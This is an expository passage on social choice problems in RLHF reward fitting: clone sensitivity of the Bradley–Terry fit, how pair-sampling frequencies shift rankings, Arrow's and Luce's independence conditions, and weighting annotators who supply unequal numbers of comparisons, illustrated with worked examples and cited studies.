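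The test favored the new method. Nasipuri and colleagues measured violations on the same comparisons they used for fitting. Ranking four statements for each of 500 questions imposes only 1,500 constraints between adjacent statements, and a reward with 768 adjustable weights could satisfy most of them even if the rankings were arbitrary. With 150 features, the new method's advantage shrinks to about two points. The results therefore don't show which reward would do better on new statements.

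The Bradley–Terry baseline was also weak. The optimizer stopped after at most 100 iterations, and every entry of θ had to lie between −1 and 1. The bound on θ hardly affects the new programs, which need reward gaps of only 0.00001, but minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss may require a θ of much larger magnitude. Hollender and Kraiczy's one-annotator example showed that limiting θ can itself cause Pareto violations.

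Even so, Bradley–Terry misordered fewer unanimous pairs than the penalized program in five of the eight tests with compressed embeddings, probably because Bradley–Terry uses individual votes. With five annotators, a unanimous preference has a net advantage of five votes, while a 3 to 2 majority has a net advantage of one. The penalized program gives both pairs the same weight, so it can violate a unanimous preference to satisfy two narrow majorities.

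## Near-duplicate responses and independence of clones

The axioms in the previous sections apply to a fixed list of responses. In preference training, a language model usually generates the responses, and it may give the same answer several times in slightly different words. These near-copies can change which response the Bradley–Terry fit ranks first, even when rewards are unrestricted and no annotator changes their mind.

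### Clones in elections

Nicolaus Tideman introduced the axiom of independence of clones in 1987. Candidates are clones if no voter ranks an outsider between them. A rule is independent of clones if removing one of them always has these effects:

- An outside candidate wins after the removal exactly when it won before.
- One of the remaining clones wins after the removal exactly when some clone won before.

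Plurality voting fails independence of clones because clones split their supporters. If 60 voters back one candidate and 40 back another, and a clone takes half of the first candidate's votes, the second candidate wins with 40 votes to 30 for each clone. Borda also fails the axiom. Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, lists instant runoff, ranked pairs and Schulze's rule (which compares candidates through chains of majority victories) among the few well-known rules that satisfy it.

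### From exact copies to near-duplicates

A language model tends to put most of its probability on a few substantive answers, each of which it can phrase in many ways. Halpern and colleagues mention paraphrases, reordered explanations and differences in length. The number of variants of each answer in the data depends largely on how the developer sampled and filtered the responses.

A developer can merge the data for identical responses before training, but two responses that differ by one synonym would survive the merge. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, therefore define a version of the axiom for near-copies. Each response has a feature vector, such as a text embedding. Let r be the reward fitted to a set of responses, and r′ the reward fitted after adding a new response x′. A training method is robust to approximate clones if, for every set and every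 tolerance δ > 0, there is a distance ε > 0 such that whenever x′ lies within ε of some x in the set,

|r′(x) − r′(x′)| ≤ δ, and |r′(z) − r(z)| ≤ δ for every z in the original set.

When a near-copy of a response is added, the two must receive nearly equal rewards, and the existing rewards must barely change. This condition applies only if the data are representative, meaning that the observed win rate for each pair equals the rate in the population. When data are scarce, comparisons involving a near-copy add information, so rewards ought to change.

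This is stronger than Tideman's axiom in that it protects every reward, not just the winner. But it covers fewer cases, because Procaccia and colleagues assume all annotators value near-copies almost equally. Tideman's clones only have to be next to each other in every ranking, even if all voters agree on which is better.

### One extra copy changes the winner

Suppose seven annotators rank three responses in the order a, b, c, and three rank them b, c, a. The developer then adds c′, a copy of c, and annotators split evenly between c and c′. The table shows the total win shares and the Bradley–Terry rewards, with a's reward set to zero.

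| Response | Win share before | Reward before | Win share after | Reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4 | 0 | 0.7 + 0.7 + 0.7 = 2.1 | 0 |
| b | 0.3 + 1 = 1.3 | −0.16 | 0.3 + 1 + 1 = 2.3 | 0.27 |
| c | 0.3 + 0 = 0.3 | −1.82 | 0.3 + 0 + 0.5 = 0.8 | −1.61 |
| c′ | | | 0.8 | −1.61 |

All ten prefer b to the copy, but only seven prefer a to the copy, so b gains more than a. With β = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives a and b equal probability, the trained model favors a by 5 to 1 without the copy and b by 14 to 1 with it.

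More generally, a comes first exactly when variants of c make up less than 40% of the list. Their share is a third before the copy and a half after it. A model that expressed c in half of its samples would therefore be trained towards b, while a model that expressed c in 30% of its samples would be trained towards a. Anyone who wanted b to win could add paraphrases of c. Adding paraphrases of b would backfire, since the first one would widen a's lead over b from 0.1 to 0.3.

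In Tideman's sense, b, c and c′ are clones, because nobody ranks a between them. A rule that is independent of clones and follows the majority when there are two candidates must pick a with or without the copy, since a beats b by 7 to 3.

The example also shows why regularized Bradley–Terry isn't robust. Before the copy is added, a's reward is 0.16 higher than b's. Afterwards, b's is 0.27 higher than a's, so at least one of the two rewards moved by 0.21 or more. This happens even if c′ is identical to c, so no ε works for a tolerance of δ = 0.2. A penalty on squared rewards shrinks these gaps, but the fit still ranks by Borda score, so the reversal remains and robustness still fails for a small enough δ.

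Procaccia and colleagues prove the failure with a population of three types, whose members answer according to the Bradley–Terry model. In their example, 64% prefer a to b, 64% prefer b to c and 55% prefer c to a. Response a has the highest Borda score, but b overtakes it when the developer adds c′, a copy of c. Majority labels don't solve the problem. Before the copy is added, the three responses tie with one win each. Afterwards, b has two wins, a has one, and c and c′ have one and a half each, counting a tie as half a win.

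### Weighting each response by its share of the space

To make the fit robust, Procaccia and colleagues give less weight to responses in crowded regions. The developer chooses a response space S, a region of the feature space meant to contain all possible responses. The weight w(a) is the fraction of S that lies closer to a than to any other response in the data, with ties split evenly. The weights add up to 1, and the weighted loss is

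L_w(r) = − Σ w(a) w(b) P(a ≻ b) log σ(r(a) − r(b)) + (λ/2) Σ w(a) r(a)².

The first sum covers all ordered pairs and the second covers all responses. The resulting fit ranks responses by weighted win share, Σ w(b) P(a ≻ b), where a's comparison with itself counts as ½. If annotators rank every response and all prefer a to b, then a does at least as well as b against every other response. The weighted fit therefore remains Pareto efficient, but it can still violate the majority axioms.

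In the ten-annotator example, suppose a, b and c each start with a third of the weight, and c and c′ then share c's third. Together, c and c′ still have less than 40% of the weight, so a stays first.

The unit square example comes from Procaccia and colleagues. The data contain responses at three of the square's corners, and the developer adds a clone of the response at (1, 1). Procaccia and colleagues calculate the weights for a clone at (0.9, 1), and the last column shows the same calculation for a clone closer to (1, 1).

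| Response | Without a clone | Clone at (0.9, 1) | Clone at (0.99, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 | 0.371 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 | 0.249 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 | 0.0025 |
| Clone | | 0.395 | 0.377 |
| (1, 1) and clone together | 0.375 | 0.420 | 0.380 |

The clone takes most of its weight from the response it resembles. Without weights, adding the clone would raise the pair's share of the list from the third that (1, 1) held alone to a half, however close the two were.

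### Why the rewards barely move

At the minimum of the weighted loss, every response a satisfies

λ r(a) + Σ w(b) σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ w(b) P(a ≻ b), summed over all b.

Adding a clone x′ of x affects these equations in three steps:

1. The other responses lose a little weight, which for the moment all goes to x. In the square, the changes in weight add up to 0.09 for the clone at distance 0.1 and to 0.01 for the one at distance 0.01.
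2. An exact copy of x takes part of x's weight. The copy has the same win rates as x, so every sum stays the same and no reward changes.
3. The near-copy x′ replaces the exact copy. If no annotator's reward changes by more than K per unit of distance, this alters each win rate by at most Kε/4, because the slope of σ is never more than ¼.

If the first and third steps alter the equations by a total of η, no reward can move by more than η/λ. The response a whose reward rises most keeps or extends its lead over every other response. Its predicted wins therefore can't fall, so λr(a) can rise by at most η. The same reasoning limits the largest fall. With K = λ = 1, the clone at distance 0.1 can move a reward by at most 0.12, and the one at distance 0.01 by at most 0.012.

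The published proof follows the same three steps, but the last one has a gap. That step bounds the change in rewards using the curvature of the loss, which depends on the smallest weight, and it takes that weight from the set without the clone. Once the clone is present, the smallest weight can approach zero, as the weight of (1, 1) does in the table. The theorem still holds because the bound of η/λ doesn't depend on the smallest weight.

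The theorem requires several conditions:

- S is a bounded region with positive volume, and closeness means straight-line distance.
- Annotators answer according to the Bradley–Terry model, and their rewards change by at most K per unit of distance.
- The data are representative for every pair of responses.
- Each response has its own independent reward, and λ is positive.

The second condition can fail for the correct and buggy programs mentioned earlier, which may have almost the same embedding but deserve very different rewards. Halpern and colleagues state a stronger form of robustness, in which one ε must work for every set of responses. In the published proof, ε can depend on the set, so the proof doesn't establish the stronger form.

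### The "Describe Paris" study

Procaccia and colleagues tested both methods on answers to the request "Describe Paris". OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and also played three types of annotator:

| Share of annotators | Really like | Mildly interested in | Very uninterested in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | romance | art | food |
| 30% | food | romance | art |
| 30% | art | food | romance |

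For each of the 1,000 comparisons in the original dataset, they drew two topics at random from food, art and romance, had the model write a description focused on each, and had a randomly chosen annotator type pick one of the descriptions. The second dataset, also of 1,000 comparisons, added a fourth topic, "restaurants", which nearly duplicates food. They then trained small neural networks on embeddings of the descriptions and averaged the results over 20 runs.

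With the standard loss, romance had the highest average reward on the original data, and art had the highest on the data with clones. The Borda scores predict this reversal. If the simulated annotators followed their tastes exactly, the total win shares would be 1.1 for romance, 1.0 for art and 0.9 for food. Adding restaurants would change the shares to 1.5 for romance, 1.7 for art and 1.4 each for food and restaurants.

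With the weighted loss and the unit cube as S, the average reward for each topic stayed about the same. Procaccia and colleagues also tried a narrower space, in which each coordinate had to be within a factor of two of the corresponding coordinate of an observed response. Romance then came first on both datasets.

The study goes beyond the theorem in one respect, because each description appeared in only one comparison, so the network had to generalize from similar ones. But Procaccia and colleagues chose the topics and tastes to make clones matter, and they acknowledge that ordinary descriptions of Paris may not divide so sharply by topic.

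### What counts as close, and how much space counts

The guarantee depends on the embedding, the distance measure and the response space. The developer chooses all three, and these choices can also decide the winner. In the ten-annotator example, if the region nearest to c fills half of S, the weighted fit ranks b first even without a copy. Procaccia and colleagues show that the weighted loss approximates the loss over all of S by treating each point as its nearest response in the data. The loss over all of S is a sensible target only if equal volumes of S deserve equal influence.

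A cube in a high-dimensional embedding space is hard to defend on these grounds. In a cube with 1,500 dimensions and coordinates between 0 and 1, a random point is about 22 units from the origin, while OpenAI's embeddings have length 1. All responses are therefore almost equally far from the point, and tiny differences decide which is nearest. Procaccia and colleagues tried the narrower space because much of the cube may not correspond to any reasonable answer.

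Computing the regions' exact volumes is also impractical in so many dimensions, so they estimated the weights from 100,000 random points. The study had about 2,000 descriptions. If their regions were equal in size, each would contain about 50 points, and its estimated weight would typically be off by 14%.

Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, criticize the weights for treating near-copies unequally. In the square, an exact copy of (1, 1) would get half of that point's weight, or 0.1875. Moving the copy slightly to the left gives it almost all of that weight. The unequal split hardly affects the rewards when the data are representative, but with scarce data it could make the fit depend on a near-copy that annotators have compared only once instead of a well-studied response.

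Berriaud and Wattenhofer propose drawing a ball of radius r around each item. Every point covered by at least one ball contributes one vote, split equally among the items whose balls contain it. With r = 0.4, this gives (1, 1) and its clone at (0.9, 1) a weight of 0.18 each and the other two corners 0.32 each. But if another item lies within 2r of the original, adding even a perfect clone reduces that other item's weight, so the guarantee for the weighted Bradley–Terry fit doesn't carry over. They also prove that, in three dimensions, no weighting can at once treat symmetric items alike, keep the total weight of each group of clones stable, and give near-copies nearly equal weights.

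Their method was designed for combining benchmark tasks and has its own difficulty with embeddings. The number of random samples needed to estimate each item's weight doesn't grow with the dimension, but the overlap between balls shrinks quickly as the dimension increases. In 1,500 dimensions, two balls whose centers are a tenth of a radius apart share only about 5% of their volume, so the method would count the two items almost separately.

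### How often clones matter

Delemazure measures how close two candidates are to being clones by the share of voters who rank another candidate between them. No rule that follows the majority when only two candidates are running can be independent of all near-clones, however small that share is. Suppose 50 voters rank the candidates a, b, c, another 50 rank them c, b, a, and one ranks them a, c, b. Then b and c are clones, and all but one voter rank a and b next to each other. If a wins, removing a should make b win, but c beats b by 51 to 50. If b or c wins, removing the winner should make the other one win, but a beats each of them by 51 to 50.

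This doesn't contradict the theorem about weighted rewards. A winner has to change abruptly at some point, while a reward can change gradually, and one voter here puts a and b at opposite ends of the ranking. (Maximal lotteries withstand exact clones but not approximate ones, according to Halpern and colleagues.)

Delemazure also measured clones in the five-person rankings from the Habermas Machine data. Of 2,581 profiles, 36.5% contained at least one pair of perfect clones, compared with 17.3% for random rankings. The table shows how often each rule satisfied independence of clones for the pairs in these profiles.

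| Rule | Perfect clones | Pairs that one of the five people separated |
|---|---|---|
| Instant runoff | 100% | 85% |
| Ranked pairs | 100% | 83% |
| Borda | 91% | 71% |

Borda therefore failed for 9% of the perfect clones, which suggests that the problem also occurs outside invented examples. But these clones are statements that five people ranked next to each other, and their texts may not be similar. Each list also had only four statements. Procaccia and colleagues leave open how common near-duplicates are in actual preference-training data and which annotator populations make them harmful.

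## How the choice of compared pairs changes the result

Adding a near-copy of a response changes the Bradley–Terry fit because annotators then compare the other responses with that answer more often. A developer can produce the same effect without adding responses by having annotators compare some pairs more often than others. Whether this is a fault depends partly on which of the two conditions called "independence of irrelevant alternatives" one applies.

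### Arrow's condition and Luce's condition

Arrow's condition, an axiom in his theorem, requires an aggregation rule to order a and b based only on how annotators compare those two.

Luce's condition, named after the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, requires people's odds of choosing a over b to be the same whatever else is on the list. Xu, Dong and colleagues explain in *RLHF and IIA* (2023) why this is implausible for text. Suppose a chatbot guesses people's favorite pet, and half of them choose "dog" over "cat". If "feline" is added to the list, dog lovers should still choose "dog", so it should keep its 50%. But under Luce's condition "dog" and "cat" must remain equally likely, and "cat" and "feline" are equally likely because they mean the same thing, so each gets a third.

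The Bradley–Terry model assumes Luce's condition. Its extension to longer lists gives each response a probability proportional to e^r, so the odds of a over b are always e^(r(a) − r(b)). For pairwise comparisons, this implies that odds multiply:

odds(a over b) × odds(b over c) = odds(a over c).

When the data don't satisfy this equation, no reward can match every win rate. The fitted reward can only approximate them, and comparisons with c then affect the order of a and b. The aggregation rule therefore violates Arrow's condition, even though the model it is based on assumes Luce's.

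In the earlier five-annotator profile, a beats both b and c by 3 to 2, and everyone prefers b to c. The table shows the Bradley–Terry rewards when annotators compare b with c less often than the other two pairs.

| Frequency of b–c comparisons, relative to each other pair | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0 | 0.31 | −1.24 |
| 40% | 0 | 0.05 | −0.90 |
| 20% | 0 | −0.12 | −0.71 |
| None | 0 | −0.41 | −0.41 |

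The leading option changes at the point where b–c comparisons are exactly a third as common as each of the other comparisons, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested a related change on Gemma 2, a language model with two billion parameters, using 2,048 synthetic comparisons of colors. After RLHF, the model nearly always answered a when the data covered only the colors representing a and b, but nearly always answered b when the data also covered c.

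### A score relative to the opponents

Suppose the developer draws both responses in each pair independently from a distribution D. With each opponent x weighted by D(x), the proof of the Borda theorem gives

Σ D(x) P(a ≻ x) = Σ D(x) σ(r(a) − r(x)), summed over all x.

The fit therefore ranks responses by their average win share against opponents drawn from D, which Halpern and colleagues define as the Borda score.

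In the five-annotator profile, a's win share minus b's is 0.1 − 0.5 · D(c), where D(c) is the share of sampled responses that are c. So a ranks above b exactly when D(c) is less than 20%. The order of two responses is the same for every D only if one of them does at least as well as the other against every opponent. Here a does better than b against a and b (counting a response's comparison with itself as half a win), but b does better against c.

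The fitted rewards may not rank responses by win share when the developer doesn't draw the two responses independently. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, see no obvious way to extend the Borda theorem to this case. In the 40% row of the table, a wins 60% of its comparisons and b wins 57%, yet b has the higher reward, which is a counterexample to the simplest extension. Each response's predicted wins still equal its actual wins, but b is compared with a more often than with c, and the fit gives b credit for facing the stronger opponent more often.

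Even with unrestricted rewards, the fit can violate Pareto efficiency if some pairs are compared more often than others. Suppose one annotator ranks four responses x, a, b, y, two rank them a, b, y, x, and two rank them y, x, a, b. All five prefer a to b. If the developer collects only comparisons of a with x, x with y, and b with y, then a beats x 40% of the time, x beats y 20% of the time, and b beats y 60% of the time. The fit matches all three rates and gives b a reward 2.20 higher than a's. Adding the other pairs, including the unanimous comparison of a with b, corrects the order only once each is about 24% as common as the original three. The guarantee for unanimous preferences therefore requires balanced comparisons as well as unrestricted rewards.

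### Opponents that change during training

Developers often sample the responses to be compared from the model they are training. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that the learned reward then depends on the policy that generated the data. If a developer collects new comparisons after each round of training, the aggregation rule changes each time.

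Suppose the developer starts the five-annotator example with a uniform reference policy and β = 1. In the first round b has the highest reward, and the trained model answers a 38% of the time, b 51% and c 11%. The developer then draws new pairs from this model and fits a new reward. The first round pushed c below the 20% threshold, so a now has a higher reward than b, by 0.19. Training the uniform reference policy on the new reward gives a 50%, b 41% and c 9%, so a replaces b as the most common answer.

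Munos and colleagues propose learning a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts which one people prefer. Its predictions depend much less on which pairs were sampled, because it doesn't have to use one number to summarize how a response compares with all the others.

Choosing pairs for their information value also changes the weights. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) builds such a method on a model with one latent score per item. If that model is right, selecting pairs this way only reduces the number of labels needed, but if annotators disagree, it can also change the winner. In the five-annotator profile, a method that concentrates on the closest contests would mostly skip the unanimous b–c comparison and so rank item a first. Gölz and colleagues raise the same concern about Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks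 language models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to users' votes, because it shows new and highly ranked models more often.

They also prove that a mismatch between the compared responses and the reference policy can greatly reduce average utility. Their construction works, for example, when annotators follow Bradley–Terry models in which a utility gap of 1 corresponds to a reward gap of 10. For 999 people in every 1,000, the utilities of responses a, b and c are 0.1, 0 and 1. For the remaining person they are 0, 1 and 0. Response a has about 100 times the average utility of b and wins 73% of comparisons with it. But b beats c slightly more often than a does (0.10% against 0.06%), because one person strongly prefers b. If c makes up 99.9% of the sampled responses, this small difference is enough to give b a higher reward than a.

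This would do no harm if the model could answer c. But if the reference policy almost never produces c, the penalty for drifting from that policy limits the model to a and b, and it chooses b. Gölz and colleagues prove that the loss in average utility can grow exponentially with how reliably annotators follow their utilities. When the developer doesn't draw the two responses independently, the loss has no upper limit. These worst-case results don't show how large the loss can be when the compared responses come from the reference policy.

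### When the dependence disappears

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that the Bradley–Terry loss equals a constant plus

Σ w(a, b) · KL( P(a ≻ b) ‖ σ(r(a) − r(b)) ), summed over the compared pairs,

where w(a, b) is the share of comparisons devoted to that pair and the KL term measures how far the predicted win rate is from the true one. If some reward predicts every rate correctly, it brings all the terms to zero at once, and the weights don't matter. Choosing different pairs then affects only how much data the developer needs, as long as the compared pairs link all the responses.

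The Bradley–Terry model fits the comparisons if everyone shares one reward and answers with Bradley–Terry noise. Pooled answers from people who disagree can also happen to fit it. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the model also fits whenever the winning and losing responses are drawn independently from two distributions, p₊ and p₋. A developer can arrange this by labeling one generator's responses as good and another's as bad. The reward is then log(p₊/p₋), which doesn't depend on the weights but does depend on the developer's choice of generators.

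A developer can test the model on groups of three responses by checking whether the odds of preferring A to C equal the odds of preferring A to B times the odds of preferring B to C. Asking each person the same question twice can help separate inconsistency within a person from disagreement between people. If answers split 60 to 40, a person's two answers match only 52% of the time when everyone has the same 60% chance of choosing the more popular response, but they always match when each person has a fixed preference (though people may also match by remembering their first answer). Finding out how preferences are distributed across people is harder. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) constructs two different populations whose answers to d repetitions of a question follow the same distribution.

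### Choosing from more than two responses

Pairwise data can fit the Bradley–Terry model even when people's choices from longer lists violate Luce's condition. Xu and colleagues study this case with two types of annotator and two types of response. Each annotator likes one type of response and is indifferent among responses of that type.

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer type 1 responses and 40% prefer type 2. In comparisons between the types, type 1 wins 60% of the time, and the fitted reward model correctly gives it a reward 0.41 higher. Suppose instead that annotators choose their favorite from a list with two type 1 responses and one type 2 response. The type 1 supporters split their votes evenly, so the responses receive 30%, 30% and 40%. Fitting the rewards with the standard loss for such lists matches these shares, which makes the type 2 reward higher by log(40/30), or about 0.29.

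Xu and colleagues proved how far this can go. Let ζ be the probability that the base model produces a type 1 response, and let k be the number of responses on each list. Among lists that contain both types, the average share of type 1 responses is

F(ζ) = (ζ − ζ^k) / (1 − ζ^k − (1 − ζ)^k).

When both types of response have equal rewards, the loss function implies that annotators will choose type 1 at a rate that depends on ζ, the share of the base model's responses that are type 1, and k, the number of responses compared at once. If the share of annotators who prefer type 1 is below that threshold, fitting the model lowers type 1's reward. When k is at least 3, both RLHF and DPO then move all probability to type 2 as the data grow, in a setup where the penalty for drifting from the base model becomes negligible. For ζ = 80%, the threshold is 60% with three responses, 66% with four and 76%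 with eight. With two responses it is always 50%, so the majority wins. With three or more, there is a perverse incentive, because the more often the base model already gives the popular type of answer, the more support that type needs to keep its lead.

One experiment tested the effect on a reward model built from PaLM 2, using the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 supplied short answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, instructed to prefer concise answers 30% of the time and informative ones 70% of the time. Each training set had 800 queries. After training on pairs, the reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test comparisons. After training on lists with one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, its accuracy fell below 50%, although the annotators still chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time. Splitting that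 70% three ways gives each GPT-4 answer about 23%, less than the 30% for the GPT-3.5 answer. The reported experiment used one question and simulated annotators, but the arithmetic would be the same for people who split their votes this way.

Xu and colleagues suggest converting each choice into several pairwise wins, but warn that this may have its own flaws. In their three-response example, counting the chosen response as beating the other two doesn't help. A type 1 response then beats the type 2 response in 30% of lists and loses to it in 40%, so type 2 has the same lead of 0.29. Full rankings, such as those OpenAI collected for InstructGPT, avoid the problem because they record each annotator's preference on every pair.

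Some training methods go wrong even when people compare only two responses at a time. Inclusive learning, which aims to reflect the range of people's preferences, uses the logarithm of a response's probability as its reward. If there are 10 equally likely type 1 responses and 100 of type 2, matching the 60% win rate makes each type 1 response 1.5 times as likely as each type 2 response, so the model gives a type 1 answer only 15/115, or 13%, of the time. Xu and colleagues expect such methods to favor long answers, because a long answer can be worded in more ways.

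### Is failing Arrow's condition a fault?

By Arrow's theorem, every ranking rule for three or more responses that respects unanimity and isn't a dictatorship violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose majorities prefer a to b, b to c and c to a. A rule that follows the majority when there are only two responses, and doesn't let other responses affect the order of a pair, would have to rank a above b, b above c and c above a, which is impossible. Kemeny's and Copeland's rules also violate independence, so the Bradley–Terry fit's violation is no reason to prefer them. Maximal lotteries satisfy a probabilistic version of Arrow's conditions, but they return a probability distribution instead of a ranking. Maskin argues that the influence of other responses can be useful because it can reflect how strongly people prefer one response to another.

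Arrow's theorem doesn't justify letting the result depend on how often annotators compare each pair. Those frequencies reflect the developer's sampling, not the annotators' preferences, and the dependence can be avoided. Once every pair has been compared often enough to estimate its win rate, Copeland's and Kemeny's rules can use those rates regardless of how many comparisons produced them. Nash learning, which looks for a policy that no other policy beats, has the same advantage. Gölz and colleagues prove that its guarantee on average utility holds for any sampling that gives each pair some chance of appearing.

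A developer can keep the Bradley–Terry loss by choosing a target distribution D and weighting each comparison of a and b by D(a) · D(b) divided by the pair's actual frequency. This restores the ranking by win share against D, and therefore Pareto efficiency for unrestricted rewards. It works poorly for rare pairs, because a few answers would carry very large weights, and it doesn't work at all for pairs that nobody has compared.

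The developer must also defend the choice of D. Equal weights depend on which responses are listed, and the clone-robust weights of Procaccia and colleagues depend on an embedding. Using the reference policy is easier to justify because it compares each response with what the model would otherwise have produced, but it lets the model's existing habits influence which answers count as good.

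## Anonymity and annotators who supply unequal numbers of comparisons

The standard Bradley–Terry loss has one term for each comparison, so an annotator who labels eleven times as many comparisons as a colleague has eleven times the weight in the fit. The usual definition of anonymity, the axiom that all voters count alike, allows this unequal weighting, even though the axiom seems to forbid it.

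### Two conditions that coincide in an election

Conitzer and colleagues define anonymity as the requirement that the result stay the same if two voters exchange ballots before submitting them. In preference training, an annotator's ballot is everything they submit. The standard loss doesn't depend on who made each comparison, so it satisfies anonymity, since exchanging two annotators' whole submissions can't change the fit.

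Equal weight is a separate condition from anonymity, and requires every annotator to count the same however many comparisons they label. In an election everyone casts one ballot, so anonymity rules out weighted voting. When annotators submit different numbers of comparisons, anonymity allows larger submissions to carry more weight, because the weight depends on the size of the submission and not on who made it.

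Suppose nine annotators prefer short answers and supply ten comparisons each, while a tenth annotator prefers long answers and supplies 110. Long answers win 110 of the 200 comparisons, or 55%, although only 10% of the annotators prefer them. The fitted reward is 0.20 higher for long answers. With β = 0.1 and a starting model that gives long and short answers equally often, the trained model gives a long answer 88% of the time. If each annotator had one vote, the fitted reward would instead be higher for short answers, by log 9, or about 2.20.

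If the tenth annotator swapped submissions with one of the others, the data would still contain 110 wins for long answers. But if they swapped tastes and each supplied as many comparisons as before, long answers would win only 5% of the comparisons.

### How unequal contributions are

In several well-known datasets, a few people supplied much of the data. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic paid crowdworkers to talk to its models and choose between pairs of responses. When Anthropic first vetted these workers, about 20 of them had produced roughly 80% of the data. It discarded the weakest preferences and weighted the remaining comparisons equally, so workers who supplied more comparisons had more influence. For *WebGPT* (2021), which trained a model to answer questions by browsing the web, five of the 56 contractors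 provided about half of the data, counting both example answers and comparisons.

Contributions to volunteer projects can be just as uneven. More than 13,500 people contributed to OpenAssistant, an open dataset of conversations, and the project encouraged them with points and leaderboards. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) report in *OpenAssistant Conversations* that a small number of "power users" supplied a significant share of the data, and warn that it probably over-represents those users' values.

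Public arenas, where anyone can vote on anonymous outputs, involve far more people. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) reports about 240,000 votes from more than 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each, but the average doesn't show how concentrated the votes are. Ebert (2025) gives more detail in *3D Arena*, which covers a site that compares 3D models. The site's 8,096 users cast a median of 8 votes and a mean of 15.2, and 3.7% of them cast more than 50. Ebert concludes that votes aren't concentrated among a few "super voters", but the published figures don't settle this, because that 3.7% could have cast anywhere from 12% to about 65% of all votes.

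Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) made contributions nearly equal in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* by asking each participant for six conversations with language models. The 1,396 participants held 8,011 conversations, an average of 5.7 each. The number of comparisons per participant still varies somewhat, because participants rated up to four responses at the start of a conversation and two at each later turn.

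A developer can correct for unequal contributions only by knowing who made each comparison. PRISM links every rating to a pseudonymous identifier. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) reports that few preference datasets keep several annotators' separate labels for the same item. MultiPref keeps these labels and distinguishes experts from ordinary crowdworkers, whereas HelpSteer2 provides only combined scores with no annotator identities. The public Chatbot Arena log contains a voter identifier, but *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) explains that it comes from the voter's network address. One person voting from home and from work may therefore appear as two voters, and several people in the same office may appear as one.

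### Dividing by each annotator's count

The simplest repair is to divide each comparison's penalty by the number of comparisons its annotator supplied. If annotator i made n_i comparisons, the loss becomes

L_eq(r) = − Σ_i (1/n_i) Σ log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)),

where the inner sum covers i's comparisons. Each annotator's weights add up to 1, and the same weights can be used in the DPO loss. In the example, each comparison from the first nine annotators gets a weight of 1/10 and each one from the tenth gets 1/110, so long answers receive 10% of the total.

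When Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT at OpenAI, they divided the loss for each prompt by its number of comparisons. Ranking nine responses produces 36 comparisons and ranking four produces six, so the division kept longer rankings from counting for more. It was part of a change that reduced overfitting and computation, and it gave equal weight to each prompt rather than to each contractor.

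As a milder option, a developer could cap each annotator's total weight, just as OpenAI capped the number of prompts from any one customer at 200. The table compares pooling, a cap equal to the weight of 50 comparisons, and equal weight.

| Weighting | Share for long answers | Reward of long minus short | Effective comparisons | Effective annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 55% | 0.20 | 200 | 3.1 |
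| Capped at 50 | 36% | −0.59 | 174 | 5.8 |
| Equal | 10% | −2.20 | 110 | 10 |

### The cost in precision

The fourth column uses a formula from survey statistics, due to Leslie Kish. If comparisons have weights w, they are as precise as

n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

equally weighted ones. With m annotators and weights of 1/n_i, the weights add up to m and their squares add up to Σ 1/n_i, so

n_eff = m² / Σ (1/n_i).

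In the example this is 100/(9/10 + 1/110) = 110. Equal weighting therefore makes the 200 comparisons only as precise as 110, which raises the standard error by 35%.

Weighting annotators equally loses much more precision when many of them contribute very little. Suppose 900 people supply one comparison each and 100 people supply 91 each. With equal weight per person, their 10,000 comparisons give an estimate only about as precise as one from 1,110 equally weighted comparisons, because 900 single answers receive 90% of the weight.

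Kish's formula treats comparisons as independent and equally noisy. This makes sense if the annotators share one taste and differ only through random error. If their tastes really differ, the tenth annotator's hundredth vote for a long answer adds almost nothing, and precision depends mainly on the number of people. Applying the same formula to people, with each person's weight equal to their number of comparisons, gives

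(Σ n_i)² / Σ n_i²

effective annotators for pooled data. The result is 3.1 in the example, compared with 10 under equal weighting. By this measure, WebGPT's 56 contractors were equivalent to at most 18 equal contributors. Anthropic's crowdworkers, at the time of the vetting, were equivalent to at most about 31, however many others took part.

Equal weighting can therefore estimate the population's preference more precisely than pooling. Suppose the annotators are a random sample, their workloads are unrelated to their tastes, and any two answers from the same person have correlation ρ. For the workloads in the example, equal weighting is more precise whenever ρ is above about 0.02, so pooling is better only if a person's answers are almost uncorrelated.

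### What equal weighting can't correct

Annotators with equal total weight across a dataset can still have unequal influence on each prompt. Usually only one person has judged a given pair, and an unrestricted reward then ranks the pair as that person did, whatever their weight. Weights matter only when annotators judge the same prompt or when the reward's shared parameters carry one person's preferences over to other prompts.

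When two annotators judge the same pair, giving each annotator equal total weight can create an imbalance. Suppose they disagree, and the first made 10 comparisons in total while the second made 110. The first annotator's answer counts eleven times as much, so the fit gives their choice a reward 2.40 higher than the alternative. Dividing each answer's weight by the annotator's number of comparisons on that prompt instead would produce a tie, but the second annotator would still have more weight across the dataset.

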